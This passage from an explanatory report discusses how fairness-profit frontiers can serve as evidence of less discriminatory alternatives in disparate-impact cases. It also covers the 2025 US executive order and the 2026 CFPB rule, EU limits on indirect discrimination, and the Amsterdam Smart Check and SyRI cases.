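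An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is a business necessity, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains. The defence can still fail if another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm to the group (a *less discriminatory alternative*).

A frontier can help a court look for a less discriminatory alternative. In the earlier example, the lender's applicants have repayment chances spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. Suppose the lender's current system earns 4,000, with a gap of 25 percentage points in approval rates. Thresholds of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B would earn 4,187.5 and halve the gap.

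But those thresholds treat the groups differently, which may be illegal. If the lender applies a single threshold to everybody, the gap is 25 points for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. The frontier therefore appears to show a fairer alternative that the lender may not be allowed to use.

The frontier that Wilms and Heitz derive includes rules that use group membership, so it is an outer limit on what is possible. If a lender's system is on the frontier, no alternative based on the same information can be fairer without lowering profit. If it is inside the frontier, there may be a lawful alternative that is fairer without lowering profit, but someone still has to find it.

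When every fairer option would leave the lender worse off, a court also has to decide how much the lender must give up. The court can read the size of the loss from the frontier, but it has to judge on other grounds whether the lender should bear it.

A lender can distort the search by defining its purpose so narrowly that only its current system qualifies. A challenger can also distort it, by trying thousands of models and presenting one that looks better by luck, so a court should ask for results on data that neither side used to choose the model.

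### US law since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed an order against the use of disparate-impact liability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that such liability violates equal treatment because it requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes. The order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the relevant regulations. It also directed the attorney general to begin repealing or amending rules under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programmes, according to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025).

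The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed disparate impact from its equal credit regulation for lenders, in a rule published on April 22, 2026. The change took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The regulation had included the concept since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the new reading contradicts about 50 years of consistent authority.

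Neither the order nor the rule can repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so an employer that ignores a less discriminatory alternative can still lose a lawsuit. Supreme Court decisions also allow disparate-impact claims about housing and about age discrimination at work, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* notes.

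The legal position in lending is less certain. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

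Disparate treatment remains illegal, which restricts several of the methods described earlier. Federal law bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics, so a lender generally cannot set one threshold for men and another for women. The 1991 employment law forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. Minimax methods can use group membership only in training and then apply one rule to everyone. This approach is easier to defend, but some legal questions about it remain unsettled. The 2026 rule also adds restrictions on special-purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can offer loans specifically to disadvantaged groups.

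### Limits in Europe

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a less harmful rule would serve the aim equally well, the current rule is hard to defend as necessary. A frontier could therefore be relevant evidence in Europe too.

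The EU also limits group-specific rules. In 2011 its Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk statistics. Amsterdam used nationality to reweight its training data, but the model did not use nationality to score applicants.

An organisation needs data about groups to check for indirect discrimination, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The law also prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only the totals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Act does not prescribe a single fairness measure or tolerance, so developers still have considerable influence over both.

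Courts can also reject a system without choosing between fairness measures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts that in 2020 a court in The Hague found SyRI, a Dutch system for identifying possible welfare fraud, unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Amsterdam's Participation Council likewise objected that Smart Check affected fundamental rights, and equalising error rates would not have answered that objection.
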